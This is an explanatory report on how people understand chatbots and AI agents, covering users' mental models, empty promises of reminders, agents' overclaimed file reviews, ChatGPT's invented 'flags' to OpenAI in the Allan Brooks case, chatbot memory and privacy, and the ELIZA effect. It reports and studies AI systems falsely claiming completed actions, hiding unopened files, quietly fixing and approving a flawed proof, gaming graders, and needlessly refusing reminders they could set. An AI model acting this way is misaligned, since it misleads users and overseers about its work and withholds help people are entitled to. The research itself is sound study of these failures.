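Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, gave 16 people four chatbots that searched the web. All the participants already used chatbots for searching, and most of those who gave their background worked in or studied design or computer science. Even so, most understood the system too vaguely to explain a particular result. Some held contradictory ideas, such as that the information came from both a loose mass of text and an organised database.

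Participants also worried about both real and imagined limitations of the chatbots, and combined them with ordinary web searches to protect themselves. They underestimated the chatbots by imagining limitations, although the extra searches would have helped them catch real mistakes.

*Building Appropriate Mental Models* (Brachman, Kunde and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that could use tools. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) reports that all 24 participants worked for a large technology company. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the results, users commonly expected the assistant to follow fixed rules or look things up in a database, and thought its answers came from retrieved information rather than from its training.

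Many people have a similar picture. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45% said that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten replies. The idea that it looks things up is partly true of an assistant with a search tool, but such an assistant can also answer without searching, so users can't assume that it searched for a particular answer.

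Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Manus or OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT. Both assistants can control a web browser and carry out whole tasks. Participants planned a holiday, made slides or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots frequently, but none had used this kind of assistant before.

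Many participants were unsure what the assistants could do, and they both overestimated and underestimated them. Some gave only the first step of a task because they thought they had to go one step at a time, and the assistant treated that step as the whole job. One participant expected to have to supply material for the slides and was surprised when the assistant did the research itself. Another expected Operator to make slides on its own, but it needed to use a website such as Google Slides. When Operator asked the participant to take over and sign in, the participant thought it was handing back the work: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me".

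Failures were hard to see even when the assistant had tools. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one error, for example when a website blocked Operator as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One participant who had missed a failure put it down to "my own ignorance of the platform".

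## Assistants that promise or report actions that never happen

Someone who doesn't know whether a chatbot can set reminders may just ask for one. If it replies "Done! Reminder set for 9 am", they have a reason to believe that it can set reminders and has set this one. If no reminder was set, the reply misleads even users who had no expectations of the chatbot. An honest reply would have corrected any who assumed it could set reminders.

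The mistake is also hard to notice in time. People sometimes spot fabricated compliance in a chat, such as a summary of the wrong article, as soon as they read it, but a reminder that was never set looks the same as a working one until it fails to arrive.

### When a promise is empty

Tang and colleagues base their definition of an empty commitment on older research into how software agents take on obligations. They write a commitment as

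c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩,

which means that x owes y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x from it. In "I'll remind you at 9 am", x is the assistant, y is the user, α is sending the reminder and φ is nine o'clock arriving. The window δ is how late the reminder can come, and ρ might be the user cancelling it.

The promise is feasible if some sequence of steps available to the assistant would carry out α when φ holds and within δ. That depends on the assistant's tools and on whether its software lets it act after the turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions, or give work to other people. If no sequence would do it, the commitment is empty. Anyone who knows the setup can detect a chatbot's empty commitment as soon as it is made. By contrast, a friend who promises to remind you and then forgets has broken a promise she could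 have kept, and you only find out afterwards.

Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons an assistant may be unable to keep a promise. In a *capability failure*, no tool can perform the action, as when an assistant without email promises to email a summary. In a *temporal failure*, the action is due when the software won't be running and nothing will start it. In an *agentive failure*, the assistant promises that someone else will act, as in "A colleague will call you back", but has no way to pass on the request.

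An assistant that has the right tool can still mislead the user. If it promises a reminder without calling the scheduler, it makes an *unanchored promise*. If it says the reminder is set when no tool call set it, it makes a *false action claim*, regardless of which tools it has.

Tang and colleagues don't count promises such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it". Any assistant that can read the file can keep this promise, because the user's next message will start the software again. The researchers also exclude general statements such as "I can set reminders", and promises in an email that the assistant drafts for the user to send.

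### One request in three setups

Suppose a user writes, "Remind me tomorrow at 9 to pay the rent." The table applies Tang and colleagues' rules to four possible replies.

| Reply | No tools | Scheduler | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you at 9", with no tool call | Empty commitment | Unanchored promise | Empty commitment |
| "I'll remind you at 9", with a call that creates the reminder | Not possible | Honest | Not possible |
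| "Done, reminder set", with no tool call | False action claim | False action claim | False action claim |
| "I can't send reminders, but your phone can" | Honest | Needless refusal | Honest |

An honest assistant with no tools has to decline a request to set a reminder, ideally while telling the user how else to get one. If the assistant has a scheduler, declining is wrong and deprives the user of a feature. It should create the reminder and then confirm it, or first ask whether the user means morning or evening.

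The memory store is easier to misjudge. The model can save a note about the rent, and the software can add that note to a later conversation, but nothing will start a conversation at nine. A promise to mention the rent the next time the user writes would be honest, as long as the model saves the note in the same turn and makes clear that no alert will arrive.

These rules check only that the model called a suitable tool. A reminder the model mistakenly set for 9 p.m. would still count as anchored.

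### How often models make such promises

Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 English requests that invite a promise. Of these, 93 were for a reminder or follow-up, and 50 each were for watching for an event, arranging a call back, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. The researchers took 114 of the requests from voice-assistant commands and 26 from customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates. Each came with a little context, such as "I'm working through my bills tonight."

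They sent every request, in each of the five setups described earlier, to four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. All are small by current standards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The instructions stated what the software could do between messages in half of the runs and left this out in the rest, as real products usually do. The models played either a general assistant or a support agent for an invented utility company. The experiment produced 23,440 replies.

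Without tools or information about the software, the general assistant failed in 45.9% of its replies, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and a false action claim in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, it honestly declined or told users how to get what they wanted themselves. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%. Adding a scheduler to the basic tools reduced the average failure rate to 14.8%, compared with 23.7% for a ticket tool and 28.8% for a memory store.

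Failure rates varied widely by type of request. Across both roles, models with no tools failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something but only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. Models may have failed so often on memory requests because "I'll remember that" is a natural way to agree. Nearly all the requests came from templates, so the 45.9% average depends on the mix the researchers chose. The failure rate on the voice-assistant commands was 26.2%.

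The support agent failed less often (30.6%) than the general assistant, but 27.3% of its promises were on behalf of a colleague or team, compared with 1.3% of the general assistant's. A company that gives its chatbot a support role may therefore also need to give it a way to reach the support staff.

Models didn't always use the tools they had. When they had a scheduler, they failed to call it for 16.4% of the promises that needed a tool call. More than half of these promises were in replies that were really asking for details, such as what time the user wanted. Without those replies, the figure was 7.6%. False claims of action were most common with the memory store, where models said in 10.4% of replies that they had saved something when they hadn't.

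Tang and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With no tools and nothing stated, it failed in only 4.4% of its replies, and it made no false action claims in any of its 5,860 replies across all conditions. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and only 1.2% of its promises were unanchored.

### How far to trust the figures

GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge. It picked out the promises in each reply without seeing which tools the assistant had, and fixed rules then decided whether the assistant could keep them. It also answered five yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether the assistant declined the request. GPT-6.1 Sol's low failure rate therefore depends on its judgement of its own replies, and human reviewers checked only the smaller models' replies.

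Two people labelled 300 of those replies, including 100 that both labelled, and they agreed almost perfectly. The automatic checker caught 92% of the failures they found, and they agreed with 69% of the failures it flagged. Its false alarms were most often honest refusals or questions that it mistook for empty promises.

Tang and colleagues estimate that the 45.9% figure is still at least 31.5% after correcting for these false alarms and adding nothing for failures the checker missed. The same calculation gives at least 24.3% for the best of the four small models, and 18.0% on the voice-assistant commands alone.

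These rates measure how often replies were misleading. The study can't show how many people would have believed the promises, because nobody in it received a reply and decided whether to set an alarm.

The rates also apply only to requests that invite a promise, and such requests used to be rare. The researchers sampled almost 50,000 WildChat replies from 2023 and 2024, and ran their checker on those with promise-like wording and on a random selection of the rest. They estimated about 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People confirmed only 7 of the 49 flagged commitments they examined, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the others were lines in a story or email that the user had asked for. Tang and colleagues expect the problem to become more common as people ask assistants to remind them of things and follow up.

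### Three fixes and their costs

If a model makes empty promises because it lacks information about its own software, the simplest fix is to supply that information. Tang and colleagues added a short factual paragraph to the instructions, including, for the setup with no tools, "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." A stricter version told the model to call the right tool immediately, never promise a later action without having scheduled it, and say plainly when no tool can help. The third fix left the instructions unchanged, but the checker read each finished reply and the same model rewrote any that the checker flagged.

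| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts about the software | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instructions on what to do | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

With no tools, the assistant can't do what the requests ask, so none of its refusals are needless. Once it has a scheduler, the stricter instructions lead it to refuse reminders it could have set. Rewriting looks much better in the table, although it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the memory setup.

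But rewriting only removes the false promise, and the user still doesn't get a reminder that the assistant could have set. None of the three fixes reliably made models use the scheduler. The result also somewhat overstates how well rewriting works, because the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and scored the final replies, so any failure it missed both times counted as a success.

A model's behaviour without tools was a poor guide to its behaviour with them. Llama readily promised reminders when it had no tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77.1% of its replies with a tool call and almost never refused needlessly. Gemma and Qwen were more careful without tools, but kept declining reminders when they had a scheduler.

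### False reports after longer jobs

Setting a reminder takes one tool call, but many assistants now do jobs with hundreds of steps. The user often sees only a final report and has to trust that the work was done.

In April 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues reported a much larger test in September 2026, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. Eight of the models were leading commercial ones, which ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four were open-weight.

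The researchers compared each final report with the record of tool calls. They counted a file as opened if the model had received at least one line found only in that file. Each commercial model's context window could hold all the files for a job, so none of these models had to skip files for lack of space.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these cases, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, by false claim or by omission, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it didn't mention the unopened files in about two thirds of its incomplete reviews.

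To see whether this mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, including a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that said their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their users at least knew that some files still needed checking.

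In a further experiment, six of the models had to share the work with *subagents*, additional agents that each handle part of a job. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. Even so, users would have received fewer misleading reports, about 183 instead of 276 in 600 runs, because many more reviews were complete.

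A model can also open a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line.

These percentages describe long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which covers 20,574 real coding sessions, provides some evidence from ordinary work. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with what the developer wanted.

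GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect record on reminders doesn't show whether it would report honestly on a long review, because setting a reminder involves little work that an agent could skip. Smyth and colleagues tested the earlier GPT-5.6 models, so their results don't settle the question either.

### Why training may produce such replies

Lack of information explains only part of the problem. When they had no tools, the small models still failed in a quarter of their replies after being told that they couldn't act later.

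Smyth and colleagues suspect that these false reports come from how companies train models after they have learned to continue text. In this stage, a grader (a person, another model or a program) scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, "I reviewed all 240 proofs" may score better than "I reviewed 90 of them", even if it is false. Claiming to have read the other 150 proofs also takes much less work than reading them. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

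Earlier studies make this plausible. Smyth and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that an assertive tone can make answers seem more factual without making them so. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it correct more often. OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Training could reward false promises in the same way, since someone who rates a reply today won't see whether a promised reminder arrives tomorrow.

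Alternatively, the graders may have been fine but the training tasks too easy. If a model always finished the work it reported, nothing in training would have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only later, on a job tedious enough for the model to leave unfinished. Specialists call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Fixing it would require harder training tasks, whereas fixing specification gaming would require graders that check the record of what the model did. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

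OpenAI has tried to remedy this by giving models impossible tasks during training and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but in Smyth and colleagues' test they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a possible one is unfinished. It doesn't show that the training had no effect, because there was no version without it for comparison.

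### What developers' rules require

Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, an assistant that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then attempt the rest of the request, or refuse if there is no way to proceed (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant breaks this rule if it answers "Sure, I'll remind you" but has no scheduler. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

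OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec's rules as how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 version of the spec acknowledges that the models in OpenAI's products don't yet fully follow it.

Companies also have reasons to avoid warnings and refusals. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant was meant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats that interrupt a conversation. Many users would welcome that, but they may need some caveats, such as "I can't contact you later."

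Developers now check their own models for false reports of completed actions. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its safety reports on its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the undesirable behaviours it found in coding work.

### ChatGPT's reports to OpenAI

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world's technology was in danger. His case also involved a simpler false belief. Once he realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, he wanted it to report the conversation to OpenAI.

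*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for ...". ChatGPT also claimed to have submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the chat for human review. None of this was true. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the flags were a false action claim, and any promise that OpenAI's staff would review the chat was an agentive failure.

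Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the full conversation and published his analysis in October 2025. He knew that ChatGPT couldn't start a human review, but its messages were so insistent that he wondered whether it had gained this ability since he left, and he asked OpenAI. The company confirmed that it hadn't. ChatGPT also couldn't see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the chat, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

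Tang and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether people believe such replies. Adler's reaction is evidence that these replies can make even an expert doubt what he knows, but he was only one person reading an extreme case. He could also ask OpenAI directly and get an answer, which most users can't count on.

Brooks has since sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, written by his lawyers, alleges that when Brooks demanded proof that ChatGPT was reporting itself, it described the incident's severity and what OpenAI's teams would do next. In another exchange, ChatGPT allegedly said that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had "triggered that manually as well". The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT lied deliberately, but Tang and colleagues define a false action claim as a report of an action that no tool call carried out, whether or not there was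 intent to deceive.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, and the complaint alleges that he had to send several emails to reach a person. Adler found that the company's replies were largely generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalisation settings. He told Nolan that people know AI makes mistakes but still hope that humans are watching and will catch the worst cases.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. The statement she quoted didn't mention the invented reports.

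## What users think the assistant remembers

A user who mentions an allergy to a chatbot may get the reply "I'll remember that". Even when the software saves the detail, the user often can't tell where it is stored, how long it will stay there or whether deleting the chat will remove it.

Lin describes two opposite errors about what chatbots remember. Some people think a chatbot remembers and learns from every conversation, while others think it starts each reply from nothing. Both groups overlook that a chatbot product can hold information in three places.

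### Weights, context window and storage

| | Model's weights | Context window | Product's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Patterns from the training data, which may include users' earlier chats | The current conversation, the instructions and anything the software retrieves | Past chats, saved memories, files and data from connected apps |
| How long it stays | As long as the company uses that version of the model | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | Until the user or the company deletes it |
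| How it returns to a reply | It affects every word the model predicts | The model uses it directly | Software picks out some of it and adds it to the context window |
| What deleting a chat does | Nothing, if the company has already trained the model on it | Ends that conversation | Removes the chat, but perhaps not the memories made from it |

A model's weights hold a compressed, incomplete version of its training data, and models sometimes reproduce pieces of it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed a man who had typed a classmate's name while using Copilot, a programming assistant. Copilot completed the line with the classmate's school ID number, which the researchers count as a leak from training data. Anyone who uses the model could see such a leak, and users can't rely on leaks to recover what they told the model last week.

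A chatbot can reliably recall a detail from an earlier conversation only if the product's software saved that detail and retrieves it for the new conversation.

### Following one allergy through ChatGPT

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a dinner recipe and mentions that she is allergic to shellfish. Later in the same chat, she asks for a paella recipe. Her earlier message is still in the context window, so the model can leave out the prawns. In a very long chat, the allergy might disappear from the window, for example if the software replaces the early messages with a summary that omits it.

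The next day she opens a new chat with memory switched off and asks for another paella recipe. The old chat is still in her account, but the software doesn't give it to the model. The model can explain what a shellfish allergy is, because that was in its training data, but it has no information that she has one, so the recipe may well contain prawns.

When memory is on, what a chatbot can recall depends on what the product saved and what it retrieves. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings, one for saved memories and one that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. It warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats, and advises using saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. A user who wants ChatGPT to remember an allergy would therefore do better to ask it to save the allergy and then check the list of saved memories, because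 models sometimes produce a confirmation without having saved anything.

If a user mentions an allergy only in passing, ChatGPT might still save it. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to (Axios, *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025). But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found health information in the saved memories of 35% of the ChatGPT users studied.

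Finally, she deletes the chat in which she mentioned the allergy. If ChatGPT had made a separate saved memory from it, that memory may remain, and the allergy can come up again in her next conversation. Deleting a saved memory may also leave the original chat in place. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The changes can take time to take effect, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. None of these deletions would change a model that OpenAI had already trained on the chat.

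### Four pictures of memory

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China by video call, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. The participants were aged 19 to 27, and most had studied engineering, science or design. From the transcripts, the researchers identified four mental models, or informal pictures of how the chatbot's memory works.

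- **A buffer for one dialogue.** Some participants thought that memory lasted only as long as a single chat. People who believe this may open a new chat to get rid of an instruction that has sent the chatbot off course.
- **Part of the training data.** Others thought that the company added their conversations to what the model had learned. One participant wondered whether it relabelled old chats and trained the model on them.
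- **An active processor.** A third group thought that the system summarised conversations or picked out points to keep. One participant imagined it placing these points in a separate "memory".
- **Admitted ignorance.** Many participants said that they didn't know how memory worked. One was an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

The active processor picture comes closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. The buffer picture fairly describes the context window, and any chatbot that has no memory between chats or has it switched off. It is wrong for a product that saves details between chats. Users who hold the training picture mix up training and memory. A company may train later models on users' chats, but ChatGPT doesn't need to be retrained to mention someone's allergy the next day.

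Zhang, Ma and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view, and interviews with 18 young, well-educated people couldn't show how common these views are anyway. The interviews are better evidence that technical training doesn't prevent confusion.

### Expecting too much memory or too little

The earlier study by Zhang, Jia and colleagues shows what people believed before ChatGPT could remember earlier conversations. The researchers read 200 ChatGPT conversations from late 2022 and early 2023, most chosen for containing a lot of personal information, and interviewed 19 users about what they shared and why.

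Ten of the 19 users thought their messages could become training data. Eight thought the messages only helped OpenAI judge the quality of the answers, so they found it hard to imagine the model repeating their words to a stranger. Fourteen didn't know they could stop OpenAI from training on their chats.

Two participants thought that ChatGPT was building a personal model for them, but the product didn't have that kind of lasting personal learning. One had noticed that its answers got better during a conversation, which the context window can explain. The other didn't want to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the model's training.

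Users of newer products have also been disappointed. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people who had set up chatbots for emotional support noticed that the chatbots did not consistently remember their conversations. The chatbots had some memory, but OpenAI limited its size, so they lost part of what users had told them.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a chatbot forgets. Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that people who think a chatbot remembers only the current conversation may reveal more, because they expect the information to disappear when the chat ends. This is a reasonable inference from the interviews, but the study didn't measure whether these participants disclosed more than the others.

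*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In this survey, 146 American chatbot users described 179 incidents in which they had shared something and later wished the AI would forget it. Some had discovered only afterwards that the chatbot had kept the information, and others hadn't thought about storage when they wrote. The researchers recruited only people with such regrets, so the survey can't show how common they are among users.

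Not all of these people misunderstood what the chatbot remembers. Some needed to share private details to get advice about a relationship, their health or a legal problem. Others wrote while drunk, distressed or short of sleep. A person in that state may share too much even if they know what the product saves.

Fear of what a chatbot might remember also causes problems. One of the people Zhang, Jia and colleagues interviewed pasted his unpublished paper into ChatGPT only a sentence or two at a time, in case it remembered all of it. If his chats were used for training, splitting up the text would have given him little protection, and opting out of training would have addressed his worry more directly.

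### What products save without being asked

OpenAI's help page describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Dash and colleagues checked this description against 2,050 saved memories from 80 regular users, who had requested copies of their ChatGPT data and donated them to the researchers. Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". The search would have missed requests in less obvious wording, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change the finding that few memories followed an explicit request.

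OpenAI's documentation also said that ChatGPT might save useful details by itself, so the practice didn't break the company's stated rules. The content of the memories is harder to reconcile with those rules. About 7% of the memories contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, such as information about health or religion, and 52% contained something about the user's psychology, such as a fear or a goal. These percentages are approximate, because the memories were labelled by a language model that agreed with human reviewers on the legal categories 74% of the time.

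A single memory may reveal little. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found details about parents, children or marital status in only 3.7% of the memories in another collection, and a postcode or street address in 29 memories. Garimella points out that such details accumulate for each user.

In June 2026 OpenAI launched a new version of a background process it calls "dreaming", which builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations, so explicit requests to save something now matter even less. The process also revises stored memories. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, in Tom's Guide, gives an example from OpenAI in which "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users who think memory is a list of things they asked ChatGPT to save would be wrong about this version.

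### Signals, switches and doubts about deletion

In interviews by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, one participant complained that ChatGPT showed when it added a memory but never showed which memories it had used in a reply. According to a guide by AI Toolbox (2026), checked against OpenAI's help pages in September, users can now see the sources under a personalised reply, correct a summary of their memories and mark a topic with "Don't mention this again". Some of these controls may be missing, depending on the user's plan, region or device.

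However, OpenAI says that the summary doesn't necessarily include every detail or source that ChatGPT can draw on. A user who finds no mention of her allergy there can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of it.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people switch memory off or delete individual items, as Xu and colleagues describe. They also offer chats that don't add to memory, called temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and incognito chats in Claude. Users have to choose this mode before they start, so it can't help someone who realises partway through that they have said too much. The name can also mislead, because a temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to AI Toolbox.

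Memory controls also change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic began sharing Claude's memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, let users edit it by topic and added default protection for sensitive subjects. Gemini can draw on a user's emails, photos, calendar and location, so it may bring up facts the user never typed into a chat.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read short descriptions of four of nine security and privacy controls and rated how each control would affect their willingness to use a chatbot.

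People liked being able to delete conversations much more than being able to switch memory off. Compared with deletion, the odds of a higher rating were 60% lower for the memory switch and 69% lower for an opt-out from training. These figures compare the controls with one another, so they don't show that a memory switch puts people off. Part of the difference came from people who wanted the chatbot to remember them and worried about what it would forget.

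Participants found the training opt-out confusing. One didn't know whether their messages would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", much like the two people in the 2024 study who believed in a personal model. Many also doubted that deletion would remove their data, and 59 of the 354 thought no control could meaningfully protect them.

Some of that doubt is justified. The study described the most popular control as permanently deleting selected conversations from the account history, but in ChatGPT, deleting a conversation may leave a saved memory in place. But people can also be too pessimistic. Someone who thinks deletion never does anything has no reason to remove a memory that would otherwise turn up in later replies.

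Xu and colleagues built a prototype that asks users in advance which subjects to keep out of memory, such as health, money or relationships, and then excludes any conversation that touches on them. Fifteen people tried it alongside a version in which they had to remove memories afterwards, and they reported a clearer understanding of what the prototype would remember and why. Each session used invented scenarios and lasted about an hour, including the interviews and questionnaires, so users' first impressions were promising, but the test provides little evidence about everyday use.

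### Why a remembered detail feels personal

When a friend remembers your allergy months after you mentioned it, you can reasonably infer that she was listening and cares about you. A chatbot that mentions the allergy can prompt the same inference, even though the product may just have added a line about it to the context window. One participant in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' interviews said that a chatbot with memory would be "like someone who knows you" and would create a sense of closeness.

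Chatbots can encourage such feelings even without any memory of past conversations. A man in the 2024 study told ChatGPT about his late brother and shared more memories as it asked for them. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of ChatGPT.

Recall can also be useful. Axios reported that a nurse suggested four vaccinations for a trip and ChatGPT suggested five, based partly on lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed with the addition. The traveller could sensibly trust the assistant more after that, at least on similar questions, without believing that it cared.

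The largest experiment found that memory had little effect on closeness. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a survey, and a third group's started each session with no personal information.

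In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful as the days went on, and they did so at about the same rate. People whose chatbot had memory noticed the difference, rating its replies as clearly more personalised, but they felt no closer to it than people whose chatbot started afresh each day.

At the end, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, with the chatbot's help. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of its impossible ideas than the group without personalisation. They may have accepted slightly more of its plausible ideas, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and accepting a plausible idea isn't overreliance. In another unplanned analysis, the number of personal details people shared rose faster when the chatbot had memory, although people didn't report opening up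 more.

The study was large enough that a big short-term effect of memory on closeness is unlikely. But it covered only five days of paid conversations on set topics, so it can't rule out a slower effect over months of using an assistant people chose themselves.

In a smaller experiment, *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) presented a chatbot either as a "Familiar" that remembered the user or as a "Stranger" that forgot them. Average closeness again grew with repeated contact, from 2.60 after the first session to 2.89 after the second. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent also felt closer to this one.

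Other results suggest that memory changes how people see a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the AI's access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health.

Trust may also depend on whether people can see what the chatbot has stored. *Remembering Things Makes Chatbots Sound Smarter, but Less Trustworthy* is a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot when they couldn't see what it had stored, and raised it when the chatbot displayed its memories.

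## Attributing intentions and feelings to the assistant

When a chatbot brings up something a user told it last month, the user may feel that it was listening. This is an example of *mind attribution*, which means judging that a system has mental capacities such as intending, remembering or feeling. People did this with computers long before language models existed. The classic example is a program that did little more than rearrange its users' sentences.

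*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program of the same name at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that exchanged typed messages with people. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied a fixed rule for the most important one. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could drop the first three words, swap the pronouns and print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever stood between "you" and "me".

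If a user's sentence had no keyword, ELIZA printed a remark such as "Please go on". Sometimes it instead printed an earlier sentence containing the word "my", with "Earlier you said your" in front. The program had only stored a rearranged copy of that sentence to use when a later one had no keyword, but a user could easily think it had been paying attention.

In its best-known form, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and this assumption helps them feel heard and understood. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and some were very hard to convince that it wasn't human.

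The most famous user was Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, according to the 1967 account quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*. But after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that even brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The story is weak evidence for that conclusion. People also want privacy when they write a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. The secretary may just not have wanted her boss to read what she typed. Some researchers who study ELIZA's history suspect that she was a composite of several users, or a running joke at MIT. Weizenbaum also didn't measure how many users believed what.

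*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on communication between people and machines, and not mainly to imitate a therapist. In his 1966 paper, he asked what people who know they are talking to a machine come to believe about it. The tendency to read too much understanding into a computer's words is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

### Why people treat machines like people

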